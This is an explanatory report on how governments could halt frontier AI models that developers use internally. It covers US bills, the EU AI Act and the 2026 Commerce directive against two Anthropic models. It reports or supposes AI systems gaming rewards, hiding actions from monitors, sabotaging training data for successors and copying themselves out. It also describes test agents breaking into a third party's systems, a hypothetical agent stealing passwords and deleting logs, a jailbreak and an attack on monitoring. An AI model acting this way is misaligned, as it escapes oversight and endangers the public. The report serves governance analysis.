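# Halting an AI Model Already in Use Inside the Company That Built It

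## What internal use is and what it means to halt it

Companies that build advanced AI models also use them for their own work, often before anyone outside has access. Internal use means the use of a model by its developer's staff, software and agents, whether or not outsiders can use the model too. An agent is a model joined to software that lets it carry out many steps and act through tools. Internal use matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, because developers now rely on them to write code, run experiments and help train the next models. A government that judged such a model dangerous might issue a stop order, a binding instruction to suspend or restrict its use. As of December 2026, no US law gives a regulator a dedicated power to stop internal use. It is also unclear what stopping would involve, since many copies of one model may be running at once,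 for different people and through different software.

Researchers mostly use the term "internal deployment" and define it more narrowly. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define it as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, deliberately drop the word "exclusively", because a model that customers can also buy may be doing safety-critical work inside the company. The wider definition is better for a stop order, since an order covering only unreleased models would stop applying to a model on the day the company signed up its first customer. Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, points out that the period of exclusive use can be short or last a model's whole life. OpenAI used GPT-4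 internally for six months before releasing it to the public.

### Weights, servers and the path of one request

A model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The weights are stored in files, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model. During training, the developer periodically saves copies, called checkpoints, and can return to an earlier one if needed. In February 2026, staff at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, noticed that a model in training, Mythos Preview, was learning to game its rewards. They discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier checkpoint, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Developers can also use checkpoints before training ends. Pistillo cites Anthropic's statement that it put several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 into provisional internal use during late-stage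 training, so a model may not have a single deployment date.

Inference is running a model to produce outputs. Suppose an engineer at Larkfield, an invented company, types a request into a terminal asking the company's unreleased model, Tern, to find out why a test fails. Agent software on the engineer's computer adds a standing set of instructions (the system prompt), relevant files and a list of tools the model may use, for example to search the code or run a command. The software sends all this over the company network with a credential, a key or access token that identifies the engineer or the software itself. A gateway checks the credential, records the request and passes it to one of many servers, each with Tern's weights loaded into its processors' memory. The server splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), computes how likely each possible token is to come next, picks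 one, adds it to the text and repeats until the reply is complete. Classifiers, usually smaller models that sort text into permitted and forbidden, may check the request on its way in and the reply on its way out.

The reply may be an answer, but with an agent it is more often a call to a tool, such as a request to run a test or open a file. The agent software carries out the call, appends the result and sends the longer text back through the gateway. Fixing a hard bug can take hundreds of these rounds, and the engineer need not be watching. Apart from temporary caches, which save repeated calculation, the server keeps nothing that the task depends on. The agent software keeps the record of the task, and the task's effects remain wherever the tools have made changes.

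Someone trying to stop this task could cancel the credential, close the gateway, shut down the servers or kill the agent software, with different results. Closing the gateway stops Tern from producing more tokens for anyone using it through that gateway. But a command the agent has already launched keeps running, and a researcher with access to the weight files could load them on a machine the gateway does not control.

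The same weights can also run under more than one name. Anthropic's (2026) system card describes Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as two configurations of one model. Fable 5 has safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks that Mythos 5 lacks. Stix and colleagues distinguish the model from the system, which includes the prompts and databases around it. A halt order that named only the product "Fable 5" would, read literally, leave the same weights running as Mythos 5.

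### What the models do inside, and how internal versions differ

Coding is the most familiar internal use. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes Mythos Preview as working on research and development, model training, security and product safeguards, sometimes with a person closely involved and sometimes without. Running experiments is closely related to coding, since an agent writes the code for a trial, launches it and reads the results. Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI's researchers used Codex, the company's coding agent, to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases.

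Models also generate exercises, worked solutions and conversations as training data for other models. A model trained on another model's outputs, or made by modifying that model's weights, is a derived model, and it can outlast the original. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. When no automatic check can judge an attempt, another model can grade it. Models also help protect the company's systems. Anthropic has automated reviewers examine changes to its infrastructure code before they take effect, and it uses its models to look for weaknesses in the sandboxes (sealed computing environments) where it trains and tests them.

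The version of a model that staff use may have different safeguards from the public one. Developers keep "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, since a model that refuses is poorly suited to research on dangerous capabilities. Staff may also have more access to the model. Customers use it through a metered and logged interface. According to Kwon and Casper's *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), some employees can rewrite the system prompt, adjust the model's behavioural guidelines or connect it to other AI systems. The internal version may also have wider permissions, which Stix and colleagues divide into reading (the company's code, research and security arrangements), writing (new code, including code for training successors) and executing (merging that code or starting jobs on the company's computers).

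In April 2025, Stix and colleagues conceded that no public evidence showed which permissions internal systems had. A year later, Anthropic provided some for Mythos Preview, which ran extensively as an autonomous agent, including in applications that used the company's computing resources, but had no permission to manage access controls. Anthropic added that limits on the model's access were not enough by themselves to dismiss any of the dangers it had studied, including a model copying itself out of the company.

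The version of a model used inside a company is not always less guarded than the one released to customers. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI requires an alignment evaluation (a test of whether the model behaves as its developers intend) that can block internal use. It also encrypts the model's checkpoints and monitors its full record of reasoning and actions. The monitoring that customers encountered at launch resembled what OpenAI was already running on its own staff's agents.

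### Five things "halt" can mean

Suppose Larkfield is preparing to release Tern next month and is still improving it with reinforcement learning. Several hundred engineers are using Tern agents to write code, Tern is writing exercises for its successor, Plover, and another copy is checking the logs of all the company's agents for signs of intrusion. A government then orders a "halt". The table shows what happens under five readings of the word. In this example, the restricted-use order forbids AI research and allows everything else.

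| Activity at Larkfield | Release ban | Training halt | Restricted use | Inference halt | Destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release to customers | Stops | Can go ahead | Can go ahead | Stops | Stops |
| Training run on Tern | Continues | Stops | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| Engineers' coding agents | Continue | Continue | Product work only | Stop | Stop |
| Exercises for Plover | Continue | Continue, unless the order covers Plover | Stop | Stop, but finished ones remain | Stop, but finished ones remain |
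| Security monitoring | Continues | Continues | Continues | Stops | Stops |
| Tern's weights | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | Gone |

A ban on releasing a model does not stop the company that built it from using it internally. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (August 2026) that Anthropic had no plans to release a model known as Model 2, but that its staff were using it "heavily" for coding, agentic work and data generation. Nobody had forbidden the release, but a ban would not have changed this internal use.

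A training halt freezes a model's weights but lets people keep using the model. It is independent of release, so either can go ahead while the other is on hold. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls and held back some larger runs for longer. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it restarted a large run on 28 August, while customers were still waiting for Astra. Larkfield could just as easily release a model while training is halted.

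Restricted use is a halt for some people or some purposes. In early August, for example, OpenAI paused only those internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Restricting use by person is fairly simple, since credentials already distinguish people, but restricting it by purpose is much harder. If a Larkfield engineer asks Tern to make a data-loading program faster, the result may serve a product, a training run or both, and the request may not show which. Kwon and Casper note more generally that a system can do operational work and be part of ongoing development at the same time. A ban on "research use" would therefore depend heavily on how Larkfield labelled its own work.

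An inference halt avoids that difficulty by stopping all use, even the useful kinds, so the security monitor shuts down along with the coding agents. It also stops reinforcement learning, which requires the model to produce attempts for grading. Larkfield could still adjust Tern's weights by training it on a fixed body of text, since that doesn't require Tern to generate any output. An order meant to freeze the model would therefore have to forbid training as well as inference. If Plover already exists, it keeps running unless the order also covers models derived from Tern.

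Destruction means deleting the weights, including every checkpoint and backup. It is the only one of the five that can't be undone by changing a setting. Larkfield would still have the training code and data, and could use them to produce a model close to Tern in another training run. If a court later found the order mistaken, Larkfield could not restore the deleted weights, and investigators could no longer examine them. A regulator acting on early and uncertain evidence therefore has good reason to prefer halting inference and locking the weights away.

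### Why outsiders see little of internal use

After a public release, users complain, researchers run tests, journalists write and competitors look for faults, so evidence about the model emerges whether or not the developer wants it to. Kwon and Casper observe that internal use produces none of this evidence, and that information leaves the company mainly when the company chooses to share it. They also note that a regulator may need to know a model's capabilities and uses to establish that it has authority over the model, but may need that authority to get the information.

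Two disclosures in Anthropic's risk report of 14 August 2026 give an idea of the delay. One was the existence of Model 2, and the other was that classifiers meant to stop models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on exchanges with contractors for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* drew attention to the lapse only after Anthropic had described it, some fifteen months after it began. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this, but the public record of internal use is largely limited to what developers have noticed and decided to report.

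Developers also have an incomplete view of their internal models. Axios reported that Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones, because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in capability. Internal systems also change without the version numbers that customers demand. Staff may retrain a model on the company's own code, connect it to new tools or split it into variants for different teams, and Kwon and Casper warn that many small changes can add up to a large one between two assessments. An outsider who knows a model's name might not know what it refers to a few months later.

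Companies sometimes agree to let outside evaluators examine their internal models and monitoring. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, an independent evaluator, access to their most capable internal models for a joint risk assessment. They also report that a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found new weaknesses. They argue that developers have only weak incentives to mislead in written reports, since a false statement may later come to light. This is limited reassurance, because outsiders have few chances to discover false statements about internal use.

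### Whether internal use needs rules of its own

The main argument for separate rules on internal use is that rules triggered by release may never apply to the models that matter most. Stix and colleagues expect developers to keep their best systems inside for longer, both to automate the scarce and expensive work of AI researchers and to keep competitors from seeing the systems. They fear that a model covertly pursuing its own goals could corrupt the research that produces its successors, or that a company could accumulate great power unobserved. The evidence for both scenarios is mostly reasoning about incentives and capabilities. Kwon and Casper's argument doesn't depend on either scenario. They argue that what happens inside a company determines which products appear later and how soon, so a rule that applies only from release takes effect late in the process.

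On the other hand, the company knows who its employees are and controls the environment in which they work, which is a reason to tolerate looser safeguards for them than for anonymous customers. This argument has some force for misuse but less for accidents. In the Hugging Face incident of 2026, agents taking part in an OpenAI test of hacking ability broke into a third party's systems, with no release involved. Another objection, which Kwon and Casper acknowledge, is that a badly drawn boundary could burden ordinary research and discourage useful experiments. Secrecy is also a legitimate concern, because reports on internal use can expose trade secrets or describe safeguards to people who want to defeat them. Charnock and colleagues also worry that news of one company shifting its computing power to internal research could push rivals to do the same. They propose giving summaries to the public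 and details to regulators through secure channels, which would address much of the concern about secrecy but not the boundary problem.

Kwon and Casper favour extending existing duties over writing a new code. If a model would face safety and security requirements on release, they argue, comparable internal use should trigger the same ones. This approach is attractive for duties that apply while a model is running, and it avoids much duplication, but it does not work for a halt. Larkfield can obey a release ban by not opening Tern to customers, but to obey an inference halt it has to find every server, credential and copy through which its own people and programs reach the model, and deal with whatever tasks Tern's agents have in progress.

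## Who could order a halt and what the order must say

Larkfield would have to do this only if someone had the power to order it. In the United States, that power would currently have to come from a law written for another purpose. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from two of the company's models. An order based on nationality is a poor way to halt internal use, because American engineers and their agents can keep using the models. Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop* that an executive order signed a week before the June directive does not settle who may halt an AI system. Perez adds that state AI laws require companies to report, assess or disclose, but do not let officials interrupt an AI system.

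California's Senate Bill 53, which Pistillo quotes, requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use. An earlier California bill, Senate Bill 1047, would have required developers to be capable of a "full shutdown", but the governor vetoed it in September 2024.

### Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act

The most detailed proposal for a stop order is section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, proposed the bill on 23 July with five cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model. The bill defines deployment as making a model available to third parties, except outsiders who are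 mainly helping to develop or evaluate it, but doesn't define internal use. Contractors' grading of Tern's answers would presumably count as development, so a careful order would list all three activities.

For this purpose, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Section 8 sets no minimum revenue, so it would cover a research company with no customers. But computation is an imperfect measure of danger, since better training methods can produce an equally capable model with fewer operations. The bill would let a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it, so section 8 would not apply to a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, however dangerous it turned out to be.

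Before issuing a final order, the Secretary must find in writing that the activity presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning one that is present or impending. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and it must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of three things: giving help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

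Some internal dangers fit this definition much better than others. If Larkfield's staff found Tern agents inside a power company's control system, the case for an order would be strong. If they found that Tern had been hiding its actions from the monitoring software, Larkfield might have to report a "critical safety incident", but the Secretary could not halt Tern without connecting the deception to a possible catastrophe. That connection would be harder to show if Tern had been secretly spoiling the exercises it wrote for Plover, since the harm would come from another model, perhaps months later. If AI research inside the company suddenly sped up, that alone would not meet the definition.

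The Secretary would learn of catastrophic risks partly from large developers, which would have to report any their models posed, including through internal use, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. The very largest, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to retain a licensed verification organisation with access to unredacted records. If this evaluator concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary. This would partly break the circle of information and authority that Kwon and Casper described. A smaller frontier developer could still receive an order, but would have no licensed evaluator inside to prompt one.

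If there is no time for a full finding, the Secretary can issue a provisional order, which is short-lived and based on a "preliminary determination". The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first. The Secretary can skip this step if the danger is too close, but must explain why in writing. A final order requires the full finding and, if the Secretary has published methods for judging such risks, a technical assessment that applies them. At each stage, the Secretary must consult the Under Secretary, who is the department's AI security chief, but does not need the Under Secretary's agreement.

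An order can stop all use of a model or only some of it. The FRONTIER Act would allow an order to limit use by person, purpose or channel of access, or to make use conditional on specified safeguards. At Larkfield, the Secretary could bar everyone except the security team from using Tern, forbid its use in building Plover, or shut off the coding tool but not the chat window. The Secretary could also allow Tern to run only while complete logging is on, which is probably easier to enforce than a limit by purpose because an inspector can check the logs.

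Read literally, section 8 of the bill appears not to let the Secretary order Larkfield to destroy Tern's weights, which is one of the five kinds of halt described earlier. The bill counts the storage of a model as a possible source of catastrophic risk, but it does not list storage among the activities that the Secretary may suspend. The Secretary could perhaps make better security for the weights a condition for lifting the order.

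Every order would have to identify the company and the model, describe the conduct that creates the risk "with reasonable particularity", and set out the grounds, the restrictions and a timetable. It would also have to describe any corrective action that would remove the danger and include rescission criteria, which are the conditions under which the Secretary must lift the order. The order would take effect when the government served it on the company. It would bind the company's affiliates and successors, and anyone else who knew of the order and joined in the forbidden activity. A cloud provider that kept Tern's servers running after receiving a copy would take a considerable legal risk. Unless the order provided otherwise, it would also cover models made by modifying the named one.

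Each violation would carry a civil penalty of up to $10 million, and each day would count as a separate violation. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day, so the maximum penalty for one violation a day would be roughly 7 per cent of its revenue, which it might be willing to pay to keep a lead over its competitors. The bill does not specify whether a thousand agents running despite an order would count as one violation or a thousand. Executives would probably worry more about the criminal penalty of up to ten years in prison for anyone who wilfully violates an order or directs someone else to.

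Section 8 would also be the only way any federal official, including the President, could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect companies from improvised orders and prevent the government from using export controls on the same grounds after a court had set aside a section 8 order.

The July text described above has since changed. In August, a cosponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, was seeking to add language on containing models after the Hugging Face incident, according to Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. The version current in December comes from Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who co-led the original, and no longer has Obernolte's name on it. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that it still includes a power to block dangerous models and that it leaves stronger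 state laws in force, whereas the July text would have overridden many of them. Their comparison does not establish whether the words "internal use" survived, and the changes are too large to assume that they did.

### The AI Kill Switch Act and a model nobody sells

Another bill from the same month, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, would require certain companies to maintain the ability to stop inference, cut off users and shut a system down. After a "covered incident", the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to do any of these things. However, the bill's definitions fit a service with customers much better than a model used only by its developer.

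To be a "covered entity", a company must operate an AI system whose training computation cost more than $100 million, make "such technology" available to third parties, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Suppose Larkfield earns $2 billion a year from an older large model, Osprey, and never releases Tern. If "such technology" means the particular model, Tern does not meet the second and third conditions, and the Secretary has no authority over it. If it means large AI systems in general, Larkfield is a covered entity because of Osprey, and its duties extend to Tern. The second reading is plausible, since the bill refers to "a covered technology of such covered entity", which could be any of the company's models. A company that sold nothing would not be a covered entity under either reading.

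The Secretary could perhaps fix this by regulation. The bill requires an update of both definitions within 90 days and every year after that, and one factor to consider is the need to cover companies whose work could advance AI capabilities in national security. But it is doubtful that a regulation could drop the third-party requirement altogether, and a company facing a shutdown would have good reason to challenge such a regulation in court.

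The definition of a covered incident causes a second difficulty. It includes interference with a shutdown instruction, a model's concealment of its capabilities or actions from a monitor, unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage, and a loss of control, but only when these occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming is testing in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave.) The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems were taking part in a test, so OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that the exclusion applied. The government could have answered that the bill defines red-teaming as something done in a "controlled environment", which the agents had left. The government's reading is more sensible, because the company's would exempt a test just when it became dangerous to outsiders. But the bill does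 not define "other structured testing", and the company's argument would not be frivolous. The bill's text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the incident, which may explain why the drafters did not address such a case.

In some respects the trigger is easier to meet than the one in the FRONTIER Act. A model that hides its actions from a monitor has caused a covered incident even if nobody is hurt, so the Secretary could order a halt without predicting a catastrophe. But the incident must already have happened, so evidence that one is about to happen would not be enough. The Secretary's order must be proportionate, but the bill doesn't list what the order must contain or set criteria for rescinding it. The company would have to preserve the weights and telemetry (automatic records of what computers and models are doing), notify users where practicable and confirm that it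 had obeyed. Defying an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day, but the bill contains no criminal penalty.

### Licences, resident evaluators and Anthropic's draft

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. This would give the government considerable control over products, but a developer that never applied for a licence could keep using its model internally unless the bill contains a separate power to stop it.

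The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, comes closer to addressing internal use. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released its outline on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Hashim and colleagues say government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before both internal and external deployment. The government could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require meaningful human oversight, which they interpret as a power to ban fully automated AI research. Most of these measures would take 18 months to start, but the Commerce Secretary would be able to issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. The wording of that emergency power matters more for a stop order than the rest of the draft does. Testing a model before internal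 deployment would not by itself authorise anyone to halt it afterwards.

Anthropic has circulated its own bill. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) reports that, under this draft, officials could stop the "release or use" of a model only when it created a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of damage above $1 billion. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. "Use" could include internal use, though a court might read it as only use by customers. According to Neely's *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* (2026), the Commerce Department would have to ask a judge to block a release.

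Anthropic's draft bill angered safety advocates. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it could make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is today. The numbers in the July FRONTIER Act are almost the same, so the judge's role is a bigger difference. Under the draft, the government would need to persuade a court before a halt began, whereas under section 8 of the FRONTIER Act the company must comply before it can contest the order. A court can act within hours when it has to. Neely welcomes a test that courts can enforce, but doubts that the regulated party should write it. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it would revise the draft.

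None of these proposals is law. Any that sponsors have formally introduced will lapse if they don't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and the sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

### The European power and the dispute over its reach

Under Article 93(1)(c) of the European Union's AI Act, which is in force, the European Commission can request that the provider of a general-purpose AI model "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

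Pistillo explains that it is an open question whether any of this applies to internal use. The Act applies to providers that place models on the European market and to those that put AI systems "into service", which it defines to include supplying a system for the provider's own use in the Union. The Act might therefore cover a company whose staff in Dublin use its unreleased model. Pistillo also considers a rule that covers providers outside Europe when the output of their system is used there. Under that rule, the Act might cover a company whose internal model in California writes code that is shipped to European customers.

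The opposing case rests mainly on two exceptions. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, and Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market or enters service. A developer could argue that a model working on its own successor falls under both. One reply to the Article 2(6) argument is that the same model usually helps with products and security too, so it does not serve "solely" for research. A reply to the Article 2(8) argument is that a model has already entered service if several hundred engineers depend on it every day. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, would also release a provider from the duties for models when it uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's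 rights. A model that writes the code for a company's products would have trouble meeting that condition.

Even if the Act does apply, Article 93(1)(c) is an awkward basis for an inference halt. It covers restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model on the market, and Larkfield could take Tern off sale across Europe while its engineers kept using it. Article 93(1)(b) may be more useful. It lets the Commission request measures to reduce a risk after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk in the Union. Suspending internal use could be such a measure, but the Commission would be basing a drastic step on general wording, and Larkfield would contest it.

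### Seven binding requirements in forty instruments

Perez surveyed forty laws and other AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping, and none fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when operation could resume. The instruments often describe stopping in mechanical terms. The EU's AI Act requires a "stop" button or similar procedure on high-risk systems, and a Korean law provides for an "emergency shutdown". Perez objects that requiring a button doesn't settle any of the legal questions, such as who may press it, on what evidence and whose knowledge counts.

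He also examined about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm, which two language models from different companies classified independently under rules fixed in advance. In about 80 per cent of the 1,213 incidents he kept, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional authority for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly the technical means for physical harms and for agents. If that is right, a statute alone would do little about Tern. However, the collection covers only incidents that became known, and harm inside an AI company seldom becomes known, so the figures are weaker evidence about internal use than about products.

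### How much evidence an order should require

The bills differ in how serious the harm must be and in how sure the official must be that it is coming. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a less serious event is enough, but it must already have occurred. The FRONTIER Act requires more serious harm but allows an order based on a forecast, and it does not attach a probability to "imminent" or "material".

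The main argument for acting on thin evidence is that an agent can do a great deal of damage while officials gather more. Most of the evidence about internal use is also inside the company, so a demanding standard favors the developer that keeps the worst records. An inference halt can also be reversed, unlike a cyberattack on a power grid. Supporters of the AI Kill Switch Act add that a reliable means of stopping makes faster progress possible. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network said in *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, from the Office of Rep. Lieu.

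Those who want to require more evidence for a halt worry about mistakes and abuse. A halt stops useful work, some of it protective, and a Secretary who needs little evidence could threaten to halt the work of a company that had displeased the President. The June directive gave some support to this worry, because the government disclosed no specific national-security finding and Anthropic replied that the weakness at issue was narrow and already known. The Trump administration has itself argued that heavy restrictions could hurt American competitiveness. Requiring little evidence might also discourage companies from looking for problems, if each worrying result in their own tests could lead to a shutdown.

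No single threshold suits every order, because the probability of harm needed to justify an order depends on what the order costs and how much of the risk it removes. Let *p* be the probability of the harm if nobody acts, *H* its cost, *e* the share of the risk that the order would remove, and *C* the cost of the order. The order is worth issuing if *p* × *e* × *H* is greater than *C*. Suppose the harm feared at Larkfield would cost $1 billion. A ten-day halt to all inference would cost $200 million and remove 80 per cent of the risk, so it is justified if *p* is above 25 per cent. Cutting Tern's agents off from outside networks would cost $10 million and remove half the risk, so it is justified if *p* is above 2 per cent. Moving from the narrow order to the full halt would remove another 30 per cent of the original risk for another $190 million, which is justified only if *p* is above about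 63 per cent.

These figures are invented, and nobody could estimate *p* so precisely during an emergency. A much larger harm would also lower all three thresholds. But the comparison supports a low standard of evidence for short, narrow orders and a higher one for long or broad orders. The FRONTIER Act partly follows this approach. It requires less evidence for a provisional order than for a final one, but it does not require more evidence for a broader order.

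### An order for Larkfield

Suppose Larkfield's licensed evaluator discovers that Tern agents, assigned to test a software update, have obtained working passwords for a regional power company's control system and deleted the log entries that would show how. No one has lost power. The evaluator refers the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who issues a provisional order under a law modelled on section 8.

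Roughly half of the items below come from the list in the FRONTIER Act, and the duties to preserve records and confirm compliance come from the AI Kill Switch Act. Neither bill requires an order to cover agents in the middle of a task or to specify which protective uses may continue. If an order omitted these points, Larkfield's engineers would have to decide them in the first few minutes.

| Item | Entry in the Larkfield order |
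|---|---|
| Authority and grounds | Provisional order of the Secretary of Commerce, on a preliminary determination that Tern's agents could black out a region with several hospitals; evaluator's referral attached |
| Who must obey | Larkfield, its affiliates, and the cloud company that hosts some of Tern's servers |
| Models | Tern under any product name, with every checkpoint and modified version; Plover, by name, because it already exists |
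| Conduct creating the risk | Holding the power company's passwords; deleting log entries |
| What must stop | All inference with Tern by staff, software or agents, and all training of its weights |
| What may continue | One copy that checks Larkfield's logs for intruders, without outside network access, for 72 hours |
| Agents in mid-task | Those with outside access stop at once; the rest have two hours to reach a safe state, in which they can do no further harm |
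| Timetable | No new tasks from the moment of service; all other use ends within two hours, apart from the log-checking copy |
| Records | Keep all weights, logs and access records; delete nothing |
| Proof | Signed statement within 24 hours, listing the servers and credentials shut off; access for inspectors |
| Corrective action and conditions for lifting | Power company has changed its passwords; Larkfield has explained how the agents got them; evaluator has repeated the task in a sealed environment without a recurrence |
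| Challenge and expiry | Ten days to request a hearing; order lapses after 45 days at the latest unless a final order replaces it |
| Contacts | One named official and one named Larkfield executive, both reachable at any hour |

Plover has an entry because the FRONTIER Act automatically covers models trained on another model's outputs only if they are developed after the order arrives.

The exception for log-checking is the entry most likely to cause an argument. It lets Larkfield keep its guard against intruders during an emergency, but the company would be relying on one copy of Tern to examine logs that other copies have already altered. The Secretary could require a different model, or a person, to check that copy's reports during the 72 hours, or could refuse the exception if an older model is ready to take over.

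## What happened when models were halted in 2026

The government order that came closest to Larkfield's in 2026 was the Commerce Department's 12 June directive against two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Customers lost access to both models within five hours of its arrival, but little is known about what happened to Anthropic's own use of them. Some pauses that Anthropic and OpenAI imposed on themselves that year affected more of their internal work, though outsiders had few ways to verify them.

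### The 90 minutes and the letter

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the less guarded configuration, only to a small group of organisations doing defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak for Fable 5 (a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards) and reported it to Anthropic. On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, according to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026). The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

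Officials spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m. Eastern time, an Anthropic source told Axios, the government called and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" it did not describe. The deadline passed at 2:30 with the models still running. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

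Some later accounts, including one by the law firm HSF Kramer, treat the 90 minutes as the time the directive allowed for compliance. According to Axios's chronology, the 90-minute deadline was set in the telephone demand, and the directive letter that followed took effect immediately. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026) reports that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic let the telephone deadline pass but obeyed the letter the same evening, which suggests that a formal order with penalties mattered more to the company than the government's claim of urgency.

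### A licence requirement that worked as a ban

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell one company that it needs a licence for particular exports without publishing a general rule. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows the department to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

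The letter required Anthropic, "until further notice", to apply for a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any destination or to any "foreign person", according to the wording that News Times (2026) reprinted from Bloomberg. The requirement included "deemed exports", which occur when someone gives controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States. The letter therefore applied to a foreign engineer in San Francisco as well as to a customer in Seoul.

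Formally, Anthropic could have kept serving everyone it had a licence to serve, but it had no licences and could not tell which customers needed them. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it suspended both models for all users. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic then updated its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. A regulator can limit a halt to some people only if the company's accounts already record whatever distinguishes them; otherwise the halt applies to all customers.

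Before the directive, according to Mayer Brown, Commerce had never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had told industry that using software remotely, without receiving the technology or source code behind it, is not an export. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department authority over remote access. The bill would be unnecessary if the department already had that authority. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the directive set aside, while Anthropic itself negotiated.

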